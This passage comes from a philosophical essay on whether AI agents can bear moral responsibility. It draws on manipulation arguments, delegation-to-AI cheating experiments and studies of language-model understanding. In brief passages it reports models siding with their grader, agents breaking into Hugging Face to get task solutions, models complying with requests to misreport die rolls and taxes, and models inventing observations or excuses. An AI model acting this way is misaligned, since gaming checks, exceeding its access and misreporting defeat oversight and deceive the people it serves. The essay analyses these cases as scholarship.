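Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, look for that difference in the machine's history. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values. They borrow another of Mele's cases. Beth is a philosopher who values many things besides work, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her the values of Ann, a colleague who happily works twelve hours a day. Beth now loves her work as much as Ann does, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.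 Yet Mele thinks Ann governs herself and Beth does not, and the only relevant difference is how they came to have their values.

According to Hakli and Mäkelä, a robot is more like Beth. Without an initial objective it would do nothing, not even learn. Engineers supply that objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it. In Mele's terms, a value is compelled if the person cannot shed it and did not arrange to have it. They conclude that the robot is not responsible for acts that stem from its objective. This holds even if it has learned to behave in ways its designers could not predict, because the objective guided the learning. They contrast the robot with a mercenary who took his values from a tyrannical father but comes to doubt them and becomes a peace activist. They made the case again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

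Their example of such an objective is the reward function used in reinforcement learning. This example fits today's agents badly, because a finished model may pursue something other than what its training rewarded, like the game-playing agent that ran past the coin. That agent didn't choose to run to the right, so it may still have an excuse. Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion doesn't require a person behind it. But if nobody intended the agent to value running to the right, this argument can excuse the agent without shifting its responsibility to its makers or anyone else.

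Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, goes further, treating all design as equivalent to covert manipulation. He distinguishes limiting what people can choose from controlling how they choose. If someone secretly blocks every option you have except ways of hurting your neighbour, you may still be to blame for hurting him, because you may have wanted to anyway, but you are not to blame if someone planted that wish in your mind. Courtenage argues that design controls how a machine chooses, because its makers want assurance that it will achieve their goal, and they get it by fixing what the machine wants and how it decides.

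Courtenage doesn't think that randomness would free the machine, because the machine never chose to rely on chance. He doesn't think the ability to rewrite its own code would free it either, since it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design. But he concedes that a design might be too weak to excuse the machine. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He does not say how weak the design would have to be.

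The o3 models that sided with their grader show that developers of learned agents have much less assurance than Courtenage assumes. This makes it harder to treat everything such agents do as their developers' own act. It doesn't mean that the agents are free, because a botched attempt to control someone's mind can still leave her unable to govern herself.

### Upbringing and shared responsibility

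The usual reply is that other people shape us too. None of us chose our genes or our parents, and if that does not excuse us, it is not obvious why having a designer should excuse a machine. Harry Frankfurt held that what counts is what we are, "rather than the history of our development", and accepted that a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Gary Watson saw no relevant difference between being determined by nature and being determined by someone's plan. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a philosophy thesis surveying this debate, notes that many people find this hard to accept about a manipulated person such as Beth.

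John Martin Fischer takes a middle position. He thinks manipulating an adult, as in Pereboom's first case, removes responsibility because it overrides the way the person already makes decisions. In his view, Plum is responsible for the killing in the second case. The neuroscientists gave Plum his way of reasoning at the start of his life, so they overrode nothing and the reasoning is his own. Mele says that compatibilists, who think we can be responsible even if our actions have determining causes, should accept that Ernie is free and responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's account, because a new machine resembles Ernie more than Beth.

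Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of determination matters, not whether there is any. *Artificial Moral Agency* objects that this still doesn't explain how design differs from upbringing. It proposes that someone is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is its "causal source", roughly the cause most strongly and reliably connected with it. Parents influence what their children do, but evolved drives, chance and the children's own reasoning usually matter more. The thesis argues that nothing comparable outweighs the influence of a machine's designers, and concludes that no existing artificial system is responsible, including those that learn.

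The test is harder to apply to a language model than the thesis implies. A model's habits come partly from text by many people who never had the model in mind. The developer's choice of text and training method may still be the strongest cause, but that would have to be shown for each kind of behaviour.

Even if a machine could be responsible, its makers would still be responsible too, since holding one party responsible need not reduce another's responsibility. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that a designer keeps a strong moral responsibility for an agent that learns, even if the agent meets the conditions that others have proposed for moral agency.

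Diana is clearly responsible for what Ernie does, whether or not he is too, because she knew what he would do and made him so that he would do it. Developers seldom know nearly as much about what their agents will do, and the manipulation argument gives no way to determine when they should have known more.

### People who leave the wrongdoing unsaid

Instructions also affect the people who give them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can have a machine cheat for them without telling it how. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting all sixes earned 60.

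In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three ways of delegating the job to a simple program. In the second study, 801 people did the same, but those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them delegated, whichever method they had. The results for those who did were very similar to the first study's:

| Method | What the person did | Share who were honest |
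|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Specified the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the program | About 50% |
| A vague goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", which is plainly a lie. Turning a dial towards profit feels more innocent, but in this task the only way to make more money was to misreport the rolls. In a separate check, other participants generally understood what each set of examples would teach the program, so the people who chose the dishonest examples mostly knew what they would get.

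The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted every dial setting except full accuracy as cheating. Someone who moved the dial by one notch may not have thought they were lying. But the examples and the dial also made people more likely to cheat as much as possible, and the results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels.

The third study had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent in ordinary language, which is how people direct AI agents today. Some participants only hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one told the agent to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is roughly the rate with explicit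 rules and far below the rate with the dial, so the study does not show that ordinary language makes people as dishonest as a vague goal does. It also did not find that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. But many of the 975 people who acted as agents refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by following their instructions.

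A fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross. The machines complied less often than before, but still carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. People also requested slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

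Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong did little to stop the three newer models from cheating in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's request. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for today's agents. But the human results are a good reason not to treat obedience as harmless, since a dishonest manager who relies on an employee needs her cooperation and quite often won't get it.

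The experiments also show why premise 1 can be false without excusing the person who gave the instruction. Someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" has not told the program which numbers to report, but she knows it can make more money only by lying, and she wants it to. The programmer who asked her agent to make the bookshop's test pass was just as vague, but she wanted a working program and may not have expected a trick. The two differ in blame because of what they knew and wanted, and their wording is at most evidence of that.

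In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people gave no instructions but picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest one when it was a machine. Someone who picks an agent because it always reports a six is responsible when it lies, even though she didn't tell it to.

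## What kind of understanding moral responsibility requires

Suppose the night manager of a care home turns off the heating in January to save money, and an elderly resident becomes dangerously cold. He might have failed to understand what he was doing in several ways. He might have misread the label on the switch because his English is poor. He might have read it correctly but had no idea how cold the rooms would get. He might have known that the resident would suffer but not seen that as a reason to leave the heating on. He might have seen the reason but felt nothing for her. Or he might have been sleepwalking, and so made no decision of his own.

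These failures do not all excuse him. An honest misreading may clear him completely, but we would think worse of him for feeling nothing. So the second half of premise 3, that whatever does not understand what it does is not responsible for it, may be true of one kind of understanding but not another. According to premise 2, machines do not understand what they do, and the two premises support the conclusion only if "understand" means the same thing in both. The difference hardly matters for a robot vacuum cleaner, which lacks every kind of understanding, but an AI agent might have some kinds and lack others.

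### Grasping what words mean

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. The rules are so good that the replies read like a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand any of them. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their form, and that however much it does this, it won't know what they mean.

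A person who recites an insult in a language she doesn't know, thinking it is a greeting, is not to blame for insulting anyone. If a computer never knows what its words mean, it is always in her position, and so is never responsible for what it says.

Her excuse is good, but Searle's claim about computers can be disputed. The best-known objection is that the person is only one part of the room. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and notes, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still understand no Chinese. His critics think this only moves the system inside the person's head. Better replies from the room would not settle the dispute, because Searle stipulated that they were already perfect.

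Bernd Stahl has a different reason for thinking that computers miss the meaning of moral statements. In *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, he argues that any situation contains endless facts and that no algorithm can determine in advance which ones matter. For example, whether it is wrong to push an old lady off the pavement into the street depends on whether a mad skater is coming, whether she has asked for the push and whether a lorry is approaching. He thinks people can tell which facts matter because they share a "life-world", a background of common experience that they acquire as they grow up.

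Stahl did not think this ruled out moral machines in principle. He thought a machine might come to understand moral talk if it could learn, had a body and emotions, and took part in conversation with people as an equal, but in 2004 he saw little hope of this in the foreseeable future. A language model meets part of his demand, because it learns what tends to matter from an enormous record of people talking to each other, without anyone writing the rules of relevance for it. It doesn't have a body or take part in conversation as an equal. How much that matters depends on whether someone can learn a way of life from its written record, and Stahl gives no argument that settles this.

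### Knowing what will happen

We usually excuse people for harm they could not have foreseen. If a machine can't foresee anything, the same excuse covers everything it does.

Not foreseeing a harm is no excuse for someone who should have foreseen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who, as an experiment, released a "worm", a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but worms were new at the time, and Batya Friedman asked in 1990 whether he had really been negligent. Responsibility therefore requires that the person could have foreseen the harm, judged by what someone in that position could be expected to know.

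Many machines can foresee consequences to some extent. A chess program calculates the results of a move many turns ahead, and a weather model can predict a flood, but neither is to blame for anything. Foresight may be necessary for blame, but it is not enough. Excusing machines because they lack foresight also becomes harder to justify as they get better at prediction.

### Recognising moral reasons

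The night manager who knew that the resident would suffer, but saw no reason to leave the heating on, lacked a different capacity, called reasons-responsiveness, which is the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the standard account of it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask how the process that led to an act, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis, would have responded to other reasons. They divide the capacity into two parts.

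Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and to recognise some moral reasons. If the manager agrees that one resident with pneumonia is a reason to keep the heating on, he should agree that two are a stronger reason. If he thinks two are no reason at all, he probably hasn't understood why one resident was a reason.

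They require much less reactivity, which is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. It is enough that in some possible situation the same process would lead him to act differently because he had good reason to. If he would have left the heating on had an inspector been in the building, then he was able to control what he did, and his failure to leave it on for the resident's sake is no excuse.

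The argument for requiring receptivity to moral reasons is that it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring a reason he could not have taken into account. The reasons against wronging people are moral ones, so it is unfair to blame a being that cannot recognise moral reasons.

Attributionists reject the first step, because they hold that people are responsible for an act as long as it reflects their judgments about what matters. If a man tortures people and cannot see anything wrong with it, that inability does not obviously excuse him, and it may be the worst thing about him. Opponents of attributionism can agree that the cruelty is his and shows what he is like, but deny that he deserves to suffer for failing to see what he could not see. Much of this dispute is about which sense of responsibility is at stake.

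Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms do not respond to reasons at all. A robot programmed to offer help whenever it sees someone struggling with heavy shopping is only carrying out an instruction, she argues, so the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot. Nobody can change what an algorithm does by persuading it; they have to program it differently. She gives the example of software that found customers for expensive, nearly worthless colleges by looking for people in poor areas who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software could not consider whether it was wrong to prey on them.

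That is a fair description of the advertising software, but people can now give an AI agent reasons in ordinary language. A user can write "if you send that letter, she'll think her son is dead", and the agent might not send it. It could be responding to the reason, or only to wording that usually comes before a refusal.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, breaks reasons-responsiveness down into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He needs the sensitivity to notice that the possible injury is morally relevant, the ability to recognise it as a reason against the short way, and enough control to take the longer way for that reason and to decide differently if the facts were different. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a person who is bad at reading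 faces may know that pain counts against an act but fail to notice that anyone is in pain.

Semler adds that someone could pass all three tests by looking up the answers in a moral rulebook, so a moral agent must also understand why the reasons count. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler says this understanding includes the ability to explain in one's own words why an act is wrong and to work out what follows in a new but similar case. Researchers can test a language model for these abilities, though a good explanation doesn't guarantee good conduct.

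### Feeling for other people

Véliz thinks these abilities depend on something deeper. She borrows the idea of a zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it means a creature that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. A "moral zombie" might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel neither joy nor guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are similar enough to it for the same argument to apply:

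1. A morally responsible being must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, it must value things and understand what it means to hurt or help someone.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can do this.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms are not morally responsible.

Véliz's third step draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move us to act morally. When we think of injuring someone, we may flinch because we remember what pain is like. Véliz doesn't require us to have felt the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman in labour, because she knows what pain is. Véliz argues that if a machine felt nothing, its "values" would just be items on a list with numbers for their weight.

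Semler's reply is the most detailed objection to this step. We can't feel other people's pain, so we have to think about it from the outside, as something they want to stop, that changes how they behave, and that is bad to cause. A being without feelings could know all of this. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can still understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. Someone whose friends have always been loyal can understand disloyalty well enough to avoid it.

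As for motivation, Semler points out that a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard need not feel anything in particular. If desires can exist without feelings, a being that feels nothing could still want other people to do well.

But everyone in these examples has felt something at some time, and Véliz can say that this makes their understanding possible. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the case partly speculative, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. That seems right. Step 3 has a similar weakness, though. In most people, feeling and moral understanding develop together, so we can't tell from our own example whether one is possible without the other.

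### Making an act one's own

The sleepwalking manager has an excuse even if he is a kind and thoughtful man when awake. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are always in something like this position:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. To take on commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
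3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Someone who promises to visit a friend knows what she has committed herself to and can later admit that she broke her word, whereas someone who knocks over a vase during an epileptic seizure has committed himself to nothing. Keshet explains the need for meaningful thoughts by contrasting a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only broken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who look at it.

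For step 4, Keshet relies on how models produce text. The software usually picks each piece of text at random, so different runs can give different answers. Keshet argues that this variation does not amount to choosing, because randomness does not make anyone the author of an act.

Suppose an agent controls the care home's heating, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to leaving it on and 0.3 to turning it off, and the random draw turns it off. Keshet is surely right that the draw was not a choice, since it took no account of the resident. But if anything weighed her health against the cost of heating, it did so earlier, when the model computed those probabilities. The operator could remove the randomness by making the software always take the likeliest option. The agent would then be more predictable, but it is hard to see why this would affect its ability to choose. So the randomness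 of the draw doesn't settle whether the model weighs reasons.

Keshet argues more broadly that the calculation itself only reflects statistical patterns in human text. He describes models as learning to predict the next piece of text, with sampling playing no part in training. This describes pretraining well but leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model has commitments, but it does mean that the model's dispositions no longer come only from imitating what people have written.

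A neuroscientist could describe someone making a promise entirely in terms of cells and chemicals, and the promise would still be real. Keshet accepts that meaningful thoughts may have a physical basis and that free actions may have causes, so he can't conclude that a model has no commitments just because its workings are statistical. His better evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and he says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. That would be a serious failing, but someone could check by showing a model both answers and seeing whether it reconciles them.

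### The intentions of the makers

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions for an action that we can judge morally. The agent must have beliefs, desires and an intention to act; it must do something outwardly; its internal state must cause what it does; its action must have an effect; and the effect must fall on someone who can be harmed or helped. She thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the first, because they lack the intention to act.

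The intention matters most to Johnson because it comes from freedom. John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun. Only John forms the intention to shoot, and Johnson attributes the difference to his freedom.

Johnson thinks computers have no such intentions, but carry those of other people. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded, so it would be wrong to treat the death like one from a falling rock. She says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways to do it. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but it learns as someone programmed it to learn, and they took a risk by releasing it.

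The landmine comparison works less well for agents that learn their behavior. A landmine explodes under pressure because its designer wanted it to, but the game-playing agent that ran past the coin wasn't doing what its developers intended. Johnson can still blame the developers for taking a risk, but that blame depends on what they could have foreseen.

She also goes further than her argument allows when she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. She calls human freedom "somewhat mysterious" and says we cannot know whether the unpredictability of computers resembles it in the way that matters morally. This is only a reason to be unsure whether computers could be moral agents.

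### Judging by what a system does

Some philosophers think that understanding requires no hidden ingredient. Daniel Dennett called something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger. Keshet objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make the beliefs mean anything to it. But Dennett thought that even for people, having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way, so Keshet's objection assumes what Dennett denied.

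According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett suggested in 1997 that a responsible computer would need to be a higher-order intentional system, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires. He did not hold chess programs responsible, and computers at the time could not reflect on themselves in this way. But he thought HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would qualify. The self-reflection requirement in the AI Futures essay is similar.

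Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. If they are right that understanding is a matter of having the right internal organisation, it makes no difference whether the parts are brain cells or computer chips. Véliz replies that a machine would only follow stand-ins for morality. A programmer might tell it never to make people cry, but then it could not vaccinate children, and the list of exceptions would never end. This is a strong objection to hand-written moral rules, but an agent that learns its behaviour doesn't need anyone to write the list. Keshet replies that two systems can behave alike without both having states that mean something to them. Most functionalists can accept this, because they also care about what happens between input and output. A giant table of stored answers, for example, might produce all the right behaviour without having the right organisation.

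Recent defenders of agency in language models have applied these ideas to free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that a language model with added memory and planning can have "functional free will", which requires it to act on intentions, have real alternatives and control what it does. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a similar test. He argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that makes choices, and ignore whether it is random or unpredictable. If he is right, the randomness of a language model's sampling is not evidence for or against its having free will.

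But premise 2 could be true even if Martela is right. An agent might choose freely between mining iron and building a shelter without understanding that some choices are wrong. The headline of the university's article also says that we need to give AI a moral compass, which suggests that an AI could have free will without one.

### A child, a dog, a psychopath and a company

These requirements are easier to judge in cases where we already have practices for holding someone responsible, or for not doing so.

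Toddlers and dogs show that sentience is far from enough for moral responsibility, though neither refutes Véliz's claim that it is necessary. A three-year-old who bites her brother can talk, feel pain and predict that he will cry. Semler says that toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Parents still ask them "why did you do that?", but largely to teach them to answer such questions. A dog that bites a visitor also feels pain, and probably affection and fear. We train it or keep it away from people, but we don't think it did wrong in the way an adult would.

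Psychopaths are a harder case. Véliz describes them as intelligent people who can report what others consider wrong but feel no guilt or sympathy and have no moral convictions of their own. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. Semler suggests that they may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but don't care about it, or that, if they are not moral agents, the cause may be their poor self-control rather than their lack of sympathy. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the answer depends on what psychopaths understand when they know the rules. Someone who knows only that other people disapprove of stealing may not have recognised any moral reason against it. Criminal courts generally still convict psychopaths, because psychopaths know what they are doing and that it is forbidden.

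A company has no feelings apart from those of the people in it, but we often hold companies responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that we are right to do so when a group faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and controls which option it takes.

One might object that a company's decisions are really just its members' decisions. List and Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors of a company that makes heaters agree that it should recall a model if, and only if, the model has a fault and the fault is dangerous enough to justify a recall. They vote as follows:

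| | Is there a fault? | Would it justify a recall? | Should we recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. To make its decision follow from its reasons, the company has to recall the heaters, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group that reasons coherently can hold views that differ from those of most of its members. They think we can hold the group responsible for acting on those views, as well as its members for their parts.

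Keshet leaves responsibility for language models with people and institutions, which is awkward because an institution has no single point of view from which it regards its acts as its own. Either commitments don't require such a point of view, or the institution's responsibility really belongs to its members. But the case of institutions helps defenders of machine responsibility less than it may seem to. As Semler notes, a company contains conscious people. They may supply the understanding, while an AI agent has no members who could do so.

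| | Young child | Dog | Psychopath | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps meaning | Increasingly | A few words and signals | Yes | Through its members |
| Can foresee consequences | Simple ones | Simple ones | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises moral reasons | Only beginning to | No | Disputed | Yes, if its procedures take them into account |
| Feels | Yes | Yes | Yes, but little guilt or sympathy | Only its members do |
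| Takes on commitments | Barely | No | Yes, though perhaps not moral ones | Yes, for example in contracts |
| Do we hold it responsible? | A little, mainly to teach it | No | Courts do, philosophers disagree | Yes, though whether it deserves blame is disputed |

Of the five requirements, recognising moral reasons best fits how we assign responsibility. The dog doesn't recognise them, and we don't hold it responsible. The child is only beginning to recognise them, and we hold children only partly responsible. We disagree about whether the psychopath recognises them, and also about whether psychopaths are responsible. Feeling fits worst, since the dog has feelings and the company doesn't, yet we hold only the company responsible.

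### Blame and answers

What we mean by "responsible" also matters most in the case of the company. If it refuses to recall a dangerous heater, an injured customer can demand an explanation from it and sue it for compensation. It is less clear that the company itself, rather than its directors, deserves resentment, because we usually want those we resent to feel the wrong they have done, and a company cannot feel it.

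Felt concern is therefore a plausible requirement for blameworthiness. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that the zombie is responsible, but accepts that philosophers who base responsibility on emotions will not be convinced. The zombie has certainly answered to its victim for the harm, but whether the victim should resent it depends on what resentment is for.

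Answerability requires less. Stahl, in *Responsible computers?*, traces the word "responsibility" back to "response" and says that whoever answers must at least be able to understand the person asking. They must also be able to give the reasons for what happened and recognise an objection to those reasons, and their answer must be true. An agent that deletes a file and then gives a plausible excuse unrelated to why it did so hasn't answered for the deletion. None of this seems to require feelings, since a psychopath who has forged a signature can tell a court exactly why he did it.

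Attributability requires an act to express the agent's own judgment or character. A machine's lasting tendency to put finishing a task above telling the truth might qualify, but attributionists would still have to decide whether such a tendency amounts to a judgment about what matters. Véliz would say it does not, because she thinks nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.

Proof that a language model feels nothing might show that it doesn't deserve blame, but not that it can't answer for what it does. To show the latter, a defender of the instruction argument would need evidence that the model doesn't understand what people ask it, the moral reasons that bear on its actions, or why it acted as it did.

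## What tests show about understanding in language models

Premise 2 of the instruction argument is that machines do not understand what they do. We usually test whether people understand something by asking them questions. If a student can explain what a haiku is, her teacher assumes that she could also recognise one, because hardly anyone who can explain the form fails to recognise it. A language model might explain it correctly and still fail to recognise one, so its good answers may be weaker evidence of understanding than the student's.

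### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) puts this problem in mathematical terms. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that returns 1 if a piece of text, such as a poem, fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. An exam works for people if any human interpretation that agrees with the correct one, *g*, on the exam questions also agrees with it everywhere else. But a model could match *g* on the exam and depart from it elsewhere, because its interpretation is one that no person would have. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote text that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the text didn't rhyme.

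The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got about 40% of the answers wrong when they had to produce an example, and about 40% when they had to edit one. When they only had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time. (The paper gives this rate as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1.)

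The researchers did not give the same tasks to a comparison group of people. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is surely right for rhymes, but plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still misjudge whether a stranger's Reddit post contains it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's may do far better. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume that a model that can define deception correctly will detect it in its own letter.

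Some more recent models still have trouble acting on what they work out. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. It reports that when models with long written reasoning started from a wrong belief, they questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution but rejected it, and in 86% of these it made up an observation.

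This fits Keshet's argument that models don't grasp meaning because they learn words mainly through their relations to other words. He adds that even models that accept images rely mostly on text. In the puzzles, the models defended their initial assumption instead of checking it against the screenshot. But people also cling to first impressions of a puzzle, and they usually still understand what it is about.

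Models do much better with written stories about other people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) used "strange stories", in which the reader has to work out why a character said something, for example because they were being sarcastic or bluffing. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, scored close to perfect. Some of their mistakes also made sense, as when two models in a related test considered that a father might be sarcastic about a messy kitchen, but decided that he had looked only at the part someone had already cleaned.

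The agents that broke into Hugging Face inferred that the company might hold the solutions to their tasks, and then found a way in. This is hard to explain without crediting them with some grasp of what a solution is and where someone might keep it. If the claim that machines understand nothing is meant to predict what they will fail to do, it is no longer true of the best agents. Searle's followers would still say that no behaviour can show that a computer grasps meaning.

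### Why right answers are weak evidence

Moral understanding is harder to test because language models have learned from an enormous amount of moral advice. When a model says you shouldn't read your sister's diary, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that reading it would betray her trust or is repeating what people usually write about diaries.

The philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally relevant reasons. In 2026, he and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test for competence. UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, describes their proposals. May says many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to a person's, and even to the *New York Times* Ethicist column's, but he thinks this is evidence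 only of performance.

To rule out memorized answers, the paper recommends new questions that can't have been in a model's training data, such as one involving artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship. It also recommends asking the same question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers depending on whether a question was multiple choice. Testers should also vary the details of each case to check that a model's verdict changes only when it should. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to your husband is usually wrong but not when you are planning his surprise party, and its verdict should be the same whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. The paper adds that tests designed for particular cultures may be needed, because values differ between cultures.

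Such a test might use three versions of a message to an agent that controls a care home's heating. The first version is: "It'll be 2°C tonight. Turn off the heating in the east wing until seven. The residents moved out on Monday." The second is identical, except that the residents "moved in on Monday". The third keeps the facts of the first but changes most of the words: "Nobody has lived in the east wing since Monday, so please don't heat it before seven, even though it'll be 2°C tonight."

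An agent that responds to the residents' safety should turn the heating off in the first and third versions, but refuse or ask a question in the second. An agent that simply obeys will turn it off all three times. One that reacts to the word "residents" when it appears near a low temperature in the request will refuse the first two requests and carry out the third.

An agent might pass by relying on memory, since people have written a lot about old people in cold rooms. The tester could therefore add a case where the residents have moved out but left their parrots behind.

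Tests like this still leave out part of the skill, because the tester has already picked out the facts that matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise moral tests for relying on such ready-made scenarios. An agent running a real care home might have to find out that people were sleeping in the east wing from a room list it had no particular reason to open.

### When the facts change and when only the words do

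*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested 12 language models on healthcare decisions, using stories adapted from earlier studies of people and varying both facts and wording. Seven of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 set-ups in total. In the main stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use that may have contributed to the illness, and Patient A has no such history.

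In one version Patient B knew the risk, in another B didn't know but could easily have found out, and in a third B didn't know and had no easy way to find out. The models treated the first two versions much alike, but held B far less responsible in the third. This is close to the usual standard for excusing ignorance. Without extended reasoning, the models also gave the kidney to Patient A in 37.4% of cases when B had known the risk, but in only 12.6% when B had no easy way to know. The people in the earlier study barely distinguished between the versions.

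The models also had the option of deciding at random. They strongly preferred it, and still did when the researchers reworded it as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". So their answers changed with a morally relevant fact and stayed much the same when only the wording changed, which is how the *Nature* paper says a competent model should behave. However, informed choice is a standard topic in medical ethics, so the models may have been applying a lesson they had read many times.

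Other studies found models much less steady. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then changed the posts while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This was hardly more than chance variation, since the models' verdicts on identical text differed 4% to 13% of the time. But retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

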